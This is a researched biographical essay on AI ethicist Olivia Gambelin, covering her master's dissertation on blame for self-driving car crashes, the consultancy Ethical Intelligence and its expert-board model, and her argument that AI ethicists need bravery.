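# Olivia Gambelin: from philosophy training to founding Ethical Intelligence

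## Philosophy, Brussels and the Edinburgh dissertation

Olivia Gambelin is an AI ethicist, someone who analyses the moral questions AI systems raise and advises the people who build or use them. She and Anna van Oosterzee launched the consultancy Ethical Intelligence in Edinburgh in 2019, and she published the book *Responsible AI* in 2024. She divides the year between San Francisco and Brussels, according to Built In's *Olivia Gambelin*. More recently, podcast hosts have introduced her as a strategist, as in SOUR's *OLIVIA GAMBELIN, AI STRATEGIST*.

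### AI ethics in the late 2010s

AI ethics is the study and practice of applying moral principles and human values to the design and use of AI. Gambelin defines it similarly in William Blair's *Can AI Be Ethical*, though she later distinguished it from "responsible AI", the industry's broader term. Its typical questions are whether a system treats people fairly, whether the people it affects can find out how it reached a decision, what happens to their personal data, and who is responsible for any harm.

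When Gambelin came to AI ethics, much of the field consisted of statements of principle. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of guidelines and found that 88% dated from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. No principle appeared in all 84, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). These counts overstate the agreement. Under "transparency", some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose a system's limitations or simply that they were using AI. Jobin and colleagues also noted a suspicion that companies were writing principles to escape regulation. Critics call this ethics washing, which means using the language or institutions of ethics to look good without changing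 conduct.

Data protection officials were also taking up ethics. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, took effect in May 2018. That October the EDPS (2018), the EU's data protection supervisor, welcomed 1,132 delegates to a conference in Brussels whose public theme was digital ethics. In his opening speech, *Choose Humanity*, the supervisor, Giovanni Buttarelli (2018), told them that the GDPR's drafters had not thought about ethics. The regulation mentions ethical considerations three times, and only for particular professions such as research. Buttarelli argued that a law sets a minimum, so a company can comply with it and still act badly. He added that the GDPR protects individuals and offers less guidance the more data processing affects people collectively.

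Buttarelli said some regulators in the audience feared that ethics would weaken the law from inside, while some companies saw a chance to replace firm duties with vague ones. Authorities from more than 15 countries nonetheless adopted a declaration on ethics and AI at the conference, according to Digital Watch's *Data protection and privacy commissioners adopt declaration on ethics and AI*. Buttarelli warned the delegates that an organisation's claim to be ethical was hollow unless it thoroughly understood the word. Gambelin had a very similar complaint about the meetings she attended, also in Brussels.

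### From Silicon Valley to Brussels

The account of Gambelin's early years comes mostly from her own interviews. The fullest is Byford and Gambelin's *Probability & moral responsibility with Olivia Gambelin* (2020), an episode of the Machine Ethics podcast. She grew up in Redwood City, California, in Silicon Valley, where technology companies tried out new products on local residents. She told Andrew Sears in *CHANGEMAKERS* that growing up there gave her technical literacy and ambition, but also a growing frustration with firms that promised to change the world and then sold another useless gadget. Her first jobs were in local start-ups, where she did whatever was needed and drifted towards digital marketing. She gives no dates for this work but places it before university. The Org's *Olivia Gambelin*, a career profile and a weaker source, lists a design and marketing consultancy for small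 businesses as her first position.

Gambelin started university in physics. In Pondering AI's *Ethical by Design with Olivia Gambelin*, she recalled an adviser suggesting that she try a logic course if she liked the theory, and the course hooked her. In 4TU.Ethics' *Interview with Olivia Gambelin, CEO of Ethical Intelligence* (2023), she said she moved to philosophy because she discovered that theoretical physics was "basically just philosophy". She was drawn to ethics, particularly moral responsibility, the question of when people deserve praise or blame for what they do.

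Baylor University's *Not ‘Can we?,’ but ‘Should we?’* confirms that Gambelin earned a BA in philosophy and entrepreneurship in 2017. Analytics India Magazine says the degree was from Baylor's Honors College. The Org, however, lists entrepreneurship as a minor, along with Italian, and also lists her as studying at John Cabot University from 2015.

Gambelin's accounts differ on when AI ethics became her goal. In the Baylor profile, she thanks people at the university for supporting her ambition "to be an AI ethicist". She told 4TU.Ethics that she came across the subject shortly after finishing her first degree, when she loved ethics but wanted to do something practical. The second version is more likely because it fits the detailed story she told Byford, and an alumni profile written years later can easily make a career look more planned than it was.

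After Baylor, Gambelin moved overseas, worked on research and marketing projects for a couple of firms, and then joined a Brussels consultancy as a researcher on data privacy, the GDPR and cybersecurity. The job's exact dates are unclear, but she received her BA in 2017 and arrived in Edinburgh in 2018, so it could have lasted little more than a year. She told Byford that people at meeting after meeting said "we need ethics". When she asked what they meant, since the field contains rival theories and many principles, they usually answered that management handled it, but she never found the managers they were referring to.

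Her question mattered in practice because someone who judges a policy by its total benefit may approve a use of medical records that someone who insists on consent would forbid, and both can sincerely say they are being ethical. At one of these conferences, which she does not name, Gambelin decided to go back and study the subject. It was probably not the large October gathering, since she seems to have been in Edinburgh by then.

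Gambelin took an MSc in Philosophy at the University of Edinburgh, with a concentration in AI ethics. She has sometimes called this a master's in AI ethics, but the university was still building a specialist programme after she left. Scottish Financial News' *First appointment made to professorial chair supported by Baillie Gifford* reported that the philosopher Shannon Vallor would arrive in February 2020 and lead the team launching a postgraduate programme in the ethics of data and AI.

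### The Beneficial AI Society

In 2018 Gambelin co-founded the Beneficial AI Society (BAIS), an official student society at Edinburgh. Ross Kelly (2019), in *New Edinburgh Consultancy Looks to Shake Up AI Ethics*, describes weekly meetings in a pub between students from different disciplines. The organisers also welcomed people from outside the university, mixed theory with case studies from local organisations, and offered handbooks to explain the jargon. Gambelin wrote a handbook called "Ethics for Computer Scientists" while at Edinburgh, according to AI Speakers Agency's *Olivia Gambelin*.

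One of her favourite discussions was about the value of personal data. She told Byford that the computer scientists and others from the hard sciences thought a single person's record was worth nothing alone, and that whoever pools many records and finds patterns in them creates the value. The philosophers and their allies replied that there would be no data to pool without the individuals who produced it, so the value starts with them.

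Gambelin made up an example to show why the disagreement matters. Suppose a program collects the times at which people brush their teeth and uses them to help dentists schedule appointments. A programmer who thinks that value arises only when data is pooled sees no harm in collecting such a trivial fact. Someone who skipped brushing that morning may feel differently because they don't want anyone to know.

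Both camps were partly right. Removing one record from a million would not change the dentists' schedule, even though the schedule depends on having such records. But the toothbrush case is about a person's interest in not being watched. That interest has no price in the dataset and does not shrink as the dataset grows, so a programmer who assumes that data with little commercial value has little moral importance will make mistakes. The philosophers' position also overlooks a problem close to the one Buttarelli saw in the GDPR. A company can use everybody else's records to make predictions about someone who withholds their own.

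The members settled nothing that night, and the conversation moved on to Marcel Duchamp's urinal, a well-known work of modern art. Gambelin thought the evening worthwhile because each side had learned that the other's view existed. She modestly described the participants as postgraduates drinking in a pub, but the meetings attracted commercial interest, which gave her and van Oosterzee the idea for their consultancy.

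### The dissertation: who is to blame for a rare crash?

Gambelin found her dissertation topic in conversations across the same divide. She kept asking people from the hard sciences who should be blamed when a self-driving car runs someone over, and they kept replying that it did not happen often and would eventually stop mattering. She called this reply the "probability intuition" and wrote her master's dissertation against it. Her argument is known only from the summary she gave Byford in a podcast conversation in May 2020. No copy of the dissertation has been found, and she may well have defined terms or answered objections in it that she left out of the conversation.

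The underlying problem is the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to be the right one to blame. *Engineering responsibility in the age of AI* (2026), whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, a site listing philosophers' work, gives two conditions for the gap. The system is autonomous enough that no human can be held accountable for the harm, and it lacks the features that would make it a responsible agent. In Gambelin's example, a car with nobody steering kills a grandmother. The engineers did not choose this outcome, and the car cannot feel remorse or serve a sentence. People still want someone to answer for the death, and when no one does, they feel that an injustice has gone uncorrected.

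According to the probability intuition, moral responsibility declines as crashes become less likely, which would avoid the problem. As engineers improve the cars, crashes become rarer, and blame needs to be assigned less often. Eventually a crash is a freak event, like lightning knocking a car off a cliff. Nobody could have predicted it, so nobody has to work out whose fault it was.

Gambelin pointed out that the argument depends on two large assumptions: that a car can become that good, and that every other car on the road is also self-driving, which removes unpredictable human drivers. She granted both for the sake of argument and argued against the conclusion.

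Gambelin's reply starts from the different degrees to which people blame one another. When someone with a long criminal record, a broken family and a bad home commits another crime, she said, people blame them somewhat less, because their past seems to leave them less in control. Someone with a clean record who commits the same crime out of boredom on a Saturday gets more blame, because they should have known better. She then applied this idea to self-driving cars. People forgave early ones a good deal, since everyone knew the technology was unfinished. As the cars improve, people expect them not to crash and judge each remaining crash more harshly. Blame per crash therefore rises as the probability of a crash falls, the reverse of what the intuition predicts. She told Byford that she had only begun to explore the idea and that it needed much more research.

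The analogy is imperfect because Gambelin's repeat offender differs from the bored one in two ways. The crime was more predictable, and the offender had less control. Control seems to explain most of the difference in blame. If predictability alone reduced blame, a notoriously careless driver would be less to blame for a crash. A long record without the hardship often makes people less forgiving, and courts commonly sentence repeat offenders more severely.

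### Blame per crash and blame in total

Gambelin and the people she was answering may also have been measuring different things: blame per crash and total blame. Suppose that early self-driving cars crash 1,000 times a year and each crash attracts 1 unit of blame, for a total of 1,000 units. Later the cars crash 10 times a year, but because people now expect better, each crash attracts 5 units, for a total of 50. Blame per crash has risen, as Gambelin argued, but total blame has fallen by 95%, much as her opponents would expect. Blame per crash would have to rise a hundredfold to keep the total level.

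Actual crash rates have fallen by less. In July 2026, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. If people blamed a robotaxi a little more than three times as much as a human driver for each crash, total blame over the same distance would be the same. The advantage also varies by city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which carried out the study, found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

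Which of the two quantities matters depends on the purpose. A transport ministry deciding whether to allow driverless cars has good reason to care about totals, above all the total number of people hurt. But the responsibility gap arises in each individual crash, so the family of someone killed in one of the ten remaining crashes still faces the question of who is responsible, even though 990 other crashes did not happen. The falling total therefore supports the claim that the problem gets smaller, but not the stronger claim Gambelin kept hearing, that nobody needs to solve it.

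### Do people blame as Gambelin predicted?

Her claim about rising blame is partly a psychological prediction, and experimenters have tested something close to it. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, asked 317 people to read five stories each about a driver whose mistake caused a crash. The driver was either a human or a machine, and the situation was simple, novel or complex. Readers gave the most blame for mistakes in simple situations, an average of 367 points summed over the five stories, compared with 306 in novel situations and 234 in complex ones. This fits the "should have known better" half of Gambelin's reply, that an error looks worse when it should have been easy to avoid. Overall, readers also blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes.

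The reason for that extra blame is harder to reconcile with her account. Franklin and colleagues rejected the explanation that people blame machines more because they think them better drivers, since readers thought the machines slightly more likely than the humans to make a mistake. They left open the possibility that people hold machines to a higher standard regardless of what they expect. One finding offers Gambelin some support: readers who trusted automated vehicles more also blamed them more, but trust accounted for less than 3% of the variation. Nobody in the experiments saw a car's safety record improve over time, which is the change her argument is about.

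Other experiments point the opposite way. Edmond Awad, who also worked on the 2021 paper, had earlier studied cars that share control with a human driver. Iyad Rahwan, another member of that team, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public would tend to absolve the technology in such crashes. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a paper on how mock jurors assign fault, notes the conflict between the two results. The results probably differ because a human at the wheel gives people somebody familiar to blame, and a fully driverless car does not. If so, the Edinburgh argument applies best to fully driverless cars, which were its subject.

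The same paper describes an experiment that poses more difficulty for her argument. Participants read about AI failures based on publicised cases, and when the failure involved a moral violation, they attributed more wrongness to the AI but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. Gambelin left open whether the blame for a crash belongs to the car, the company or the programmer. If people respond to car crashes as those participants did, the extra blame she predicted would go to the car, the only one of the three that cannot be held accountable, and the responsibility gap would widen.

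### Blame given and blame deserved

All of this concerns how much people blame, while the dissertation's conclusion, as Gambelin reported it, was about moral responsibility. Moving from one to the other needs an argument, because crowds blame scapegoats and excuse popular offenders. Some philosophers, following P. F. Strawson, connect the two more closely by holding that being responsible is simply being a fitting target of reactions such as resentment. But they still have to say "fitting", because a reaction can be misplaced. Rahwan relies on the same distinction when he suggests that regulation may have to correct the public's "under-reaction" to crashes in shared-control cars, since people can under-react only if the right amount of blame doesn't depend on what they feel.

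Gambelin's reply would be better founded on a model of blame that *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* takes from the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues. In this model, blame for unintended harm depends on whether someone had a duty to prevent the harm and whether they had the capacity to. The model describes how people judge, but duty and capacity are also sensible tests of what someone deserves. They also clarify the criminal analogy, because hardship excuses a crime where it reduces a person's capacity to act otherwise, while being predictable doesn't make a crime more excusable.

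Applied to cars, the tests divide the remaining crashes into two groups. A company whose cars almost always avoid a certain kind of collision has shown that it can prevent that kind. If one happens anyway through a fault the company could have found, Gambelin is right that the company deserves more blame than a pioneer would have deserved ten years earlier. Her opponents are right about a crash caused by lightning, since no one could have prevented it and no one deserves blame. But to establish that a crash was a freak accident, investigators have to ask who could have prevented it and whether they had a duty to, which is the question the probability intuition was supposed to make unnecessary.

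## Founding Ethical Intelligence and how it worked

Gambelin was still a student when she founded Ethical Intelligence in June 2019 with Anna van Oosterzee, who was taking Edinburgh's master's degree in Mind, Language and Embodied Cognition. They tested their methods on three clients over the summer and launched the company publicly at an Edinburgh bar on 29 August, according to Scottish Business News (2019).

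### The launch and the first clients

The University of Edinburgh's *Philosophy graduates launch tech ethics consultancy* describes three early projects. The founders wrote a charter on the ethical use of data for the Data for Children Collaborative, which was working on childhood obesity. They advised the investment firm Franklin Templeton on how it partners with other companies, and were about to travel to California to help it carry out their recommendations. They also worked on a project for the university on using technology to support students who might be vulnerable to mental health difficulties.

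Edinburgh Innovations, the university's commercial arm, introduced the founders to lawyers and accountants and gave them a place on a 12-week summer accelerator that came with £3,000. They had an office in the Bayes Centre, a new university building. Mark Sprevak, an associate professor of philosophy at Edinburgh, joined the board, alongside Gary Bernstein of the network Tech Scotland Advocates and Andrea Bonime-Blanc of the consultancy GEC Risk Advisory. The university was also a partner in the Data for Children Collaborative, with UNICEF and the Scottish Government. Franklin Templeton was therefore the only one of the three clients without an obvious tie to the university, so the client list is weaker evidence of commercial demand than it first appears.

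The university said the founders had a team of 15 ethics experts. Scottish Business News described three teams of five or six postgraduates, who did the pilot work in June and July. *Our Ethical Assessment is Now Live!*, the account by the client, the Data for Children Collaborative, also mentions postgraduate students, who were on a summer internship. The 15 experts may have been these students or a separate group. Either way, students did much of the first client work.

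Most later biographies don't mention Van Oosterzee. By May 2020 Gambelin was introducing herself to Byford as "the founder and CEO", and Baylor University's profile says she founded the firm without mentioning a partner. A 2023 European Commission speaker page and the author biography from Kogan Page, which published her book, also call her "the founder". The title isn't false for a co-founder, but it gives the impression that she started the firm alone. Utrecht University's *Anna van Oosterzee* lists a doctoral candidate at its Ethics Institute who, given her name and field, is likely the same person. Neither founder seems to have explained publicly when or why the partnership ended.

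### What the firm offered companies

Gambelin told Kelly that there was a large demand for advice on AI ethics and a large supply of people who could give it, but "nobody in the middle". She thought a doctorate in either machine learning or ethics was too narrow a preparation for the work. The firm would bring the two kinds of specialist together and translate their knowledge for businesses. It would not write software, and Van Oosterzee told the university that its products were documents such as risk analyses, protocols and project proposals.

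Gambelin told Byford that she had two kinds of ideal client. One was a company that felt pressure to be ethical and wanted to learn what its customers were asking for. The other was a company developing a powerful new technology that knew it could help or harm thousands of people and wanted to address this before going further. She joked that her team would greatly enjoy working with the second kind.

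Her first selling point was that ethics reduces what the firm called "ethical debt". The phrase comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for the extra work a shortcut creates later. A team that ships messy code to meet a deadline saves a week, but every later change takes longer. The extra time is like interest on a loan. A team takes on ethical debt when it skips a moral question. Suppose a company releases software that ranks job applicants without checking whether it marks women down. A test might have taken a few days, but two years later the company has to rebuild the system, apologise to its customers and perhaps defend itself in court. The Carnegie Council (2023), an ethics institute, warns that companies often repay such debt "with considerable interest".

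The analogy is weaker on who is harmed. Technical debt mainly hurts the company that ran it up, whereas much of the harm from the biased software falls on women who never got an interview. If nobody discovers the bias, the company may lose nothing. Gambelin told Sears that ethical risks threaten both companies and society, which is true, but only the risk to the company gives it a financial reason to hire a consultant. The argument works best for harms that are likely to be discovered.

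The second selling point was that ethical limits lead to better design. Engineers with little memory or battery power to work with must look for cleverer solutions, and Gambelin thought ethical limits had the same effect. Without such limits, she told Sears, a team takes the easiest option. A company that refuses to search applicants' social media, for example, has to work out which skills the job really needs.

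She developed the idea in an essay for the first issue of the firm's magazine. The issue, *Ethics as a Service* (Ward, Roome and colleagues, 2021), collects articles on selling ethical advice to technology companies. She argued that good innovation begins with an unsolved problem, and that people's wish for control over their data or for fair treatment by algorithms is a source of such problems. Ethics also helps a company decide where it can safely "fail fast", the start-up habit of testing ideas quickly and dropping the bad ones. A failed button colour does little harm, but a company should never risk a failure that damages users' wellbeing.

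Anat Elhalal gave a more cautious view in the same issue. She had been head of AI technology at Digital Catapult, a British innovation agency, and helped write the paper that coined the phrase "ethics as a service". She said that work on responsible AI normally slows product development. She believed the long-term benefits were worth it, but that "more data is needed to convince most companies". Proven's *Ethical Intelligence*, a later sales listing for the firm on a marketplace for start-ups, describes Responsible AI as "proven" to win customers' trust, retain staff and cut development costs, but cites no data.

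### Grey, or black and white?

At the launch, the founders told the university they wanted to turn "the grey of tech ethics into black and white" for businesses. By May 2020 Gambelin was telling Byford that "ethics is anything but black and white". She also admitted that the firm was still working out how to be useful inside a business.

The two remarks are partly compatible. A company may have to decide whether to release a product while a moral question remains open, and an adviser can help it reach a clear decision for clear reasons. But a client could easily have taken the launch promise to mean that the experts would supply the right answer.

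The ethical assessment that grew out of the firm's work for the Data for Children Collaborative is closer to the 2020 remark. It has a few fixed principles, but it is mainly a list of questions that a project team works through at the start, during the project and when communicating the results. The questions are left to the team's judgement, although permission to begin is a yes-or-no decision. Each member then signs a "Driving License", a pledge to put children's needs and rights before the project's requirements.

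### The expert network

The firm relied on a network of outside specialists for its expertise, mostly academics and independent consultants. Gambelin told 4TU.Ethics that this allowed it to be "a very big and very small company all at once". The network grew from 15 experts in 2019 to over 30 in May 2020 and 79 in November 2022. These figures come from the firm or its founders and count everyone it could call on, whether or not it was paying them. Each client had a board of three experts, but the firm does not appear to have published how many boards it set up.

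Gambelin's later biographies mention the "world's largest network" of Responsible AI practitioners. The phrase appears in her Kogan Page biography, in the notes to Byford and Gambelin (2024), *Responsible AI strategy with Olivia Gambelin*, and in an event biography from AOP, a publishers' association. The wording is so similar that all three probably come from text by Gambelin or the firm, so they amount to one claim by an interested party. None includes a membership figure or names a rival. The network was bigger than at least one competitor, a similar board at Northeastern University in Boston, which had just over 40 experts according to Campus Technology's *AI Ethics Advisory Board Offers Guidance* (2022). But showing that it was the world's largest would require a count of the other networks and an agreed definition of a practitioner.

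### The EI Ethics Board, step by step

In 2022 the firm turned the network into a product, the EI Ethics Board, which gave a company its own small panel of advisers. By then, according to Baylor University, the firm had moved from large organisations towards start-ups and smaller companies, which could rarely afford their own ethics teams.

The firm vetted the experts before they met clients. Most heard of the network by word of mouth and applied through an online form. In a first interview, the firm checked that applicants had the skills they claimed. In a second, it tested how well they solved problems and whether they could discuss a client's worries without judging the client. The firm then trained those who passed to use its method.

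When a company signed up, the firm looked at its technology, its industry, the country it worked in and any special needs. It then chose three experts whose skills and working styles fitted together. One usually came from management, one from a technical field and one from the client's industry. For the company with the applicant-ranking software, that might mean a former executive, a machine-learning researcher and a recruitment specialist. Gambelin did not describe any of the three places as reserved for a moral philosopher, which is surprising given what she had told Kelly about combining ethicists with engineers. The firm may have intended training in a common method to make up for this.

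The company talked to its board and tracked open questions on an online platform. The same three advisers stayed with the company because Gambelin thought employees would speak more honestly to people they knew. If none of the three could handle a problem, the company could turn to the rest of the network. The only published price seems to be $6,000 in the Proven listing, reduced to $4,800 for users of the marketplace. The listing gives no period, so the fee could have covered a year's advice or a single project.

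The advice rested on three "pillars". The first was regulation, including upcoming laws such as the EU's AI Act. Gambelin treated compliance as the least a company should do. The second was good industry practice in running teams, managing change and building company culture. The third was mainly value sensitive design, in which designers find out whom a technology will affect and what those people value, then build those values into the product from the start.

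In the recruitment example, the board would first ask what the law requires of hiring software, then who in the company has the authority to stop a release and whether that person would use it. Value sensitive design adds the applicants' point of view. If applicants care most about knowing why they were turned down, the engineers need to know this before they build the system, so that they can choose one that can give reasons.

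### Ethics washing and the paid adviser

A company that hires an ethics board pays the people who judge it. It can ignore their advice or end the contract, and until then it can tell customers that it has an ethics board. This leaves the model clearly open to ethics washing.

Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, describes how companies can choose the principles that restrict them least. Ethical Intelligence was open to this danger because, in van Oosterzee's words at the launch, it started from "the internal values of a company", so a company with low standards could get advice that reflected them. In an early article that reads like a press release, Scottish Business News reported that the firm helped companies "prove ethical authenticity" and improve public opinion of them. Tasioulas (2025), in *To the shoemakers and the ship builders*,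 complains more broadly that big technology companies have reduced "ethics" to self-regulation at best and "corporate PR" at worst.

When 4TU.Ethics asked about misuse, Gambelin replied that the market was so young that her clients came because they wanted ethics. She accepted that the risk was real and listed precautions. The client's leaders had to work closely with the board monthly or quarterly, the firm monitored its clients, and the board designed protocols that the firm could check.

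These precautions would probably put off a company that wanted only a badge for its website, since monthly meetings take up executives' time. They are less effective against a company that attends every meeting and then rejects any advice that costs money. The protocols are the best of the three because they leave a record of whether the company tested its software for bias before release. But the firm doing the checking depended on the client's fees, and Gambelin mentioned no outside auditor and no duty to publish the results. Northeastern's board also charged for its advice, but its chairs could turn down a request if they had ethical concerns. Gambelin described no such rule, though the firm may have refused clients in practice.

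The EI Ethics Board fits van Maanen's own recommendations in one respect. Van Maanen blames the weakness of AI ethics partly on its reliance on general principles, and wants ethicists to begin with questions and a thorough understanding of the particular case. Three advisers who stay with one company are well placed to gain that understanding. The first pillar also partly answers Tasioulas's complaint, because a client that must obey the law before anything else is not simply regulating itself.

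### Evidence of results

The best outside evidence of the firm's work comes from its first summer. The Data for Children Collaborative says that it began its ethics pack in 2019 with Ethical Intelligence, whose student interns worked with the Collaborative's delivery director, Alex Hutchison, on a charter and protocol. The Collaborative says it then developed the material further with the Responsible Data for Children initiative and added that initiative's seven principles.

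*Code of Ethics*, a data.org profile of the Collaborative, reports that the finished assessment influenced confidentiality policies in HIV work, the wording of reports on children in poverty, and the release of UNICEF's Climate Risk Index for children. The profile credits the Collaborative's five-person team and does not name Ethical Intelligence. The firm can fairly claim a share in the assessment's origins, but it is unknown how much of the interns' draft survived into the finished version.

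The evidence for the later consulting is weaker. The founders of Anyone, an app for five-minute advice calls, described their "ethical product roadmap" as one of their most important business decisions, but they said this in the firm's own magazine. No independent evaluation of the EI Ethics Board seems to exist.

### The firm in 2026

Ethical Intelligence was still active in mid-2026, at least as the host of a professional community. In May and June it was taking registrations for monthly online meetings of what it now calls the EI Network. *Talking to Machines* was about how governments should regulate AI that sounds human, and *Equitable & Responsible AI* was about international cooperation. Each meeting consisted of a 20-minute talk and 35 minutes of discussion, with no recording. Seven people had signed up for one and eight for the other while registration was still open, so final attendance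 may have been higher.

The firm describes the network as a community of "practitioners, leaders, and innovators", and people still have to apply to join. It is unclear whether the network still matches members with paying clients. Gambelin was still consulting in October 2025, when Jacob Ward's podcast *The Rip Current* introduced her as an adviser to AI companies in Silicon Valley and regulators in Brussels. The episode's description does not mention Ethical Intelligence.

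## The article on the AI ethicist's job, board seats and recognition

By 2020 companies were hiring "AI ethicists" without agreeing on what they should do or what skills they needed. In *Brave*, Gambelin (2020) proposed a preliminary definition of the job, which she held herself. She began with what an ethicist does for AI, then discussed what working in a company adds, and ended with bravery, the trait she thought everything else depended on. The article appeared in October, sixteen months after she co-founded Ethical Intelligence.

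### What an AI ethicist does

Gambelin thought the job's name caused part of the confusion. *The Chief AI Ethics Officer* (Sweidan, 2021) explains that it sounds so much like the name of the field that people assume only the ethicist has the power to change anything. Gambelin saw the ethicist as only one of the people needed. *Brave* (Wright, 2021), a summary of her article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian non-profit, explains that others are needed because people with different backgrounds notice different risks. A lawyer may spot a tricky definition in a system's description, and a member of the public can say how the system would affect their life. With self-driving cars, an ethicist can discuss the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to steer a runaway tram away from five people and into one. But engineers have to turn any answer into code, and the public, especially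 older people, can say what they need the cars for.

The ethicist's own task is to work out from moral principles what is right or wrong in a particular case and explain it without making colleagues defensive. In a later interview, Analytics India Magazine's *You Got To Have A Strong Backbone To Be In This Career*, Gambelin joked that she was "part therapist" because she started most meetings by telling people they were not bad people. She also explained why ordinary decency is not enough for the job: a person makes an ethical decision in private life once, whereas an AI system repeats it. A recruiter who misjudges an applicant harms one person, but a program with the same prejudice harms everyone like that applicant.

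An ethicist working in industry also needs to understand how companies make bad decisions. Gambelin's example was IBM, which released facial recognition technology that misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. She thought it unhelpful to ask why IBM had released a harmful product, because the question assumes that somebody weighed the harm and approved it. The company may not have known enough about the bias, or staff may have been under pressure to release the product. She wanted ethicists to notice such "illogical" influences without excusing them.

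This is good advice because the two explanations call for different remedies. If IBM's staff did not know about the bias, better testing would have helped. If they knew and released the software anyway, more testing would have changed little, and the company needed someone who could delay the release. "Illogical" is a misleading word for the second case, though, because a manager whose promotion depends on meeting a launch date is acting logically in meeting it.

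### Should an ethicist be able to code?

Gambelin told Analytics India Magazine that it is "actually better" if an AI ethicist does not code. She said code distracts from the larger questions, and that the ethicist is there to ask why a team is building something while the engineers deal with how. Most users are not programmers either, so an ethicist who doesn't code brings a point of view the team would otherwise lack.

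She did expect an ethicist to understand the technology in theory, including the difference between supervised and unsupervised learning. A supervised system learns from examples that people have labelled, so an ethicist should ask who chose the labels. An unsupervised system finds its own patterns in unlabelled data, so the ethicist should ask what those patterns mean and how the company will use them.

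Research on this job suggests that the theoretical knowledge has to go fairly deep. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Staff with backgrounds in ethics, law and design often struggled to turn principles into instructions that engineers could use. In one of the studies, some engineers tried to stop a system from discriminating by sex just by deleting that information from the data, which often fails because the system can infer a person's sex from other details. An ethicist needs to know more than the vocabulary to catch this mistake, but doesn't have to write code.

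Gambelin is therefore probably right that an ethicist does not need to code. Her stronger claim, that coding makes an ethicist worse, is harder to accept. A programmer can also ask why a product should exist, and the boards that Ethical Intelligence later assembled for its clients usually included a technical specialist.

### Ethics above the law

In the interview, Gambelin used Facebook's targeted advertising, which she described as legal, to illustrate her view that the law is only a minimum. Users may still ask why the company collects their data and whether it violates their dignity. *Brave* describes a similar case, in which a company keeps the raw data behind an AI system private in one country, where the law requires it, but not in another. The company has broken no law, but Gambelin thought an ethicist might still have to object.

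The ethicist's grounds for objecting are less clear. In Wright's summary, the ethicist steps in to protect the company's reputation. In the interview, Gambelin said that holding to higher ethical standards than the law requires earns customers' trust, and she imagined an ethicist telling a boardroom that a product would be profitable at first but would destroy the company in the long term. Many of the practitioners in Deng and colleagues' review also give commercial reasons for moral conclusions because this persuades managers, but several of the studies warn that relying on such reasons too heavily can turn ethics into branding.

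Like the firm's argument about ethical debt, the tactic fails when the harm costs the company nothing. An ethicist needs much more courage to oppose a product that causes this kind of harm, and neither of Gambelin's examples is such a product.

### Why bravery?

Gambelin told Analytics India Magazine that the idea came from talking to other AI ethicists, who kept raising the same theme. An ethicist may be the only person in a meeting who opposes a profitable product. She said that even the best ethics charter is useless if its author is too frightened to speak. *Responsibility is not only a role*, a report by the software company Kainos, quotes her article on how it feels to know that "your points may jeopardise such an enormous profit".

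The ethicist also takes a personal risk, because colleagues may blame them for the lost income if the company cancels the product. Sometimes a moratorium, a general pause on a technology, eases the pressure on the ethicist, because people can say that society was not ready instead of calling the ethicist difficult. But the rules that follow a moratorium may be weak, and the ethicist may have to object again to a product that complies with them.

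Gambelin's dissertation was about crashes for which nobody seemed to be the right person to blame. A company's ethicist is an obvious person to blame, which helps everyone else avoid responsibility. But if blame should depend on a person's duty and capacity to prevent harm, an ethicist who warned against a product but had no power to stop it deserves very little.

### Bravery without authority

Gambelin described computer scientists as "very opposed" to working with ethicists. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, however, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly ethics workers at technology companies, who found the product teams around them largely agreeable. Some colleagues became defensive, but many said they wanted to help and then had no time before the launch. Bravery is much less useful with friendly colleagues on a deadline than in a hostile meeting.

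Senior managers set the deadlines and seldom gave ethics workers the authority to require changes before a launch. A former engineer said that no vice president would back a team that got in the way of somebody's product. Another interviewee, whom the researchers call Dave, had started his company's work on AI ethics. He left because he expected to be the one telling teams to abandon products at the last minute, with no protection if he became a whistle-blower. He said people in that position were often too junior to be making those decisions.

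All the companies in that study had about 6,000 employees or more. Deng and colleagues found that start-ups give this work even less support than large companies do, because start-ups are struggling to survive. An ethicist at a start-up can talk directly to the founder, though, which might make the job easier.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) uses interviews with 25 people and a survey of more than 300 to study product managers, who often control a team's time and budget. Some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely where leaders were committed and the organisation had clear principles, though a survey cannot prove that leadership caused the difference. Still, one employee is unlikely to make up for a lack of commitment from leaders.

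Relying on bravery is also unfair. Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that people from marginalised backgrounds felt more pressure to speak up and took greater risks when they did. A company that requires bravery may end up choosing people who can afford to lose their jobs.

In the interview, Gambelin said technology companies still had to work out where ethicists fit, who has the power to decide and whether leaders support them, and she did not claim that bravery was enough. Those questions deserve more attention than the ethicist's character, because a company can settle them before it hires one.

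### Would more ethicists help?

Wright agreed with Gambelin about bravery but suggested that companies place several ethicists in different parts of the organisation, so that somebody notices problems sooner. This would help with a problem described by one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, who had a background in philosophy and thought that teams were annoyed mostly because ethical advice arrived late, when changing the product was expensive. Ethicists with colleagues would also be alone less often. But hiring more of them would not by itself give them the formal power to delay a launch.

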